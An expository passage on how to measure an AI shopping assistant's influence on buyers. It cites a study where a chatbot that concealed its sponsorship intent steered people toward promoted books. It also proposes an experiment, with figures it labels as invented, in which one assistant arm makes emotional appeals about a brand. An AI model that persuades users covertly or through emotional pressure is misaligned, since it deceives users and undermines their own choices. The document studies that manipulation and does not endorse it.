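| Veto for every version | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, if his earlier self rates each run |
| Limits on change and on error | Allowed | Allowed up to the limit | Blocked | Allowed up to the limit |

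The limits come closest to the judgments most people would make, though they allow a little advertising and might stop Sam halfway. But to apply them, a company needs separate estimates of beliefs and weights, which it can't get from its logs.

### An experiment that separates the mechanisms

Researchers can estimate beliefs and weights separately by randomly assigning people to different kinds of influence and measuring more than their choices. Some recent experiments do part of this. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after people received AI recommendations. People who already held a strong belief hardly moved when the recommendation confirmed it, and moved much more when it contradicted them. Those in between moved less than the people it contradicted. Researchers therefore need to measure participants'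 starting beliefs, since the same message will affect groups differently if those beliefs differ.

For the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers randomly designated one in five books as sponsored and had participants shop for a book. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books and concealed its intent, people chose one 40.7 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance. They could then keep the book or take a dollar instead, and could revise this decision after learning which books were sponsored. This tests whether people want what they chose, but the 40.7 percent doesn't separate the effects of information and pressure, since a chatbot that talks about a book can both inform and pressure.

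To separate them, researchers could recruit 4,000 people who have never heard of headphones B. Everyone would read the same description of A and B, score both for sound, answer fixed-facts questions and then use a shopping assistant briefly on ten days. The researchers would randomly assign them to four groups of 1,000:

- With the neutral group, the assistant talks about deliveries and returns.
- With the information group, it reports the genuine listening tests once and is neutral afterwards.
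- With the repetition group, it shows B's name and logo every day and makes no claims about B.
- With the emotional group, it says that it would be sad to see them miss out on B, and gives no further facts.

Afterwards, participants would score the sound again, choose between A and B for real, and answer fixed-facts questions that give the brand names and the scores from the start. Eight weeks later, participants would choose again. The following figures are invented to show how one would read the results:

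| Group (invented figures) | Average score for B's sound | Chose B | Chose B with the facts fixed | Chose B eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.0 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Information once | 6.0 | 65% | 46% | 61% |
| Repetition | 5.0 | 55% | 54% | 47% |
| Emotional appeal | 5.4 | 60% | 52% | 46% |

With groups of this size, a difference of less than about 4 or 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Information raised B's share by 20 points, and almost all of that increase disappears when the question holds the facts fixed. These people changed their beliefs about the sound, but not how much each feature matters to them. To check whether they responded to the strength of the evidence, the researchers could tell half of them about a test with five listeners and the other half about one with 500.

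Repetition raised B's share by 10 points, and 9 of those remain when the facts are held fixed, so beliefs about the listed attributes can't explain much of the change. The effect had largely worn off eight weeks after the showings stopped. The emotional appeal raised B's share by 15 points, of which 7 remain when the facts are held fixed. The other 8 came from people rating B's sound more highly, although the assistant had given them no evidence about it. If a study had recorded only beliefs, this part would have looked like learning.

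A real assistant does several of these things at once, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects, as with the tests and the logo in Lena's case. One more group should therefore receive both information and repetition, and another should use the assistant exactly as the company sells it.

### How such an experiment can mislead

The initial questions may themselves influence people. Asking someone to score the sound of two pairs of headphones draws attention to sound, and could leave all four groups caring more about it than ordinary shoppers do. The researchers can test whether the questions changed later choices by skipping them for a random half of each group.

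It is also hard to use repetition or emotion without conveying information. A participant who sees B every day may infer that it sells well, and one whose assistant sounds worried may suppose that the assistant has information about A. Telling some participants that a lottery picked the brand would help, as in the earlier test of familiarity. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This is less likely when they must give up money to keep the headphones, but the fixed-facts questions are still hypothetical.

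When people quit a study, the results can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the emotional appeal changes nobody's mind, and 450 of the 1,000 people in that group would choose B while 550 would choose A. If the appeal annoys 200 of those who prefer A so much that they quit, 450 of the remaining 800 choose B. The share choosing B rises from 45 to 56 percent, so the appeal seems to have worked. The researchers should pay everyone to answer the final questions, including people who stopped using the assistant, and should analyse participants in the groups they were originally assigned to.

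Participants go back to other recommender systems before the delayed follow-up, which can distort its results. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives a formal model in which a temporary intervention raises how much people consume of some kind of content. If the platform had underestimated their taste for it, and updating is worthwhile, it revises its recommendations and people consume more of that content later as well. Similarly, other shops might keep showing B for weeks to someone from the repetition group who looked it up once. This continued exposure could keep B's share high, and the researchers would mistake that for a lasting change of taste. They could ask participants to record where they had seen B since the experiment, or run the study with an invented brand that no other shop can recommend.
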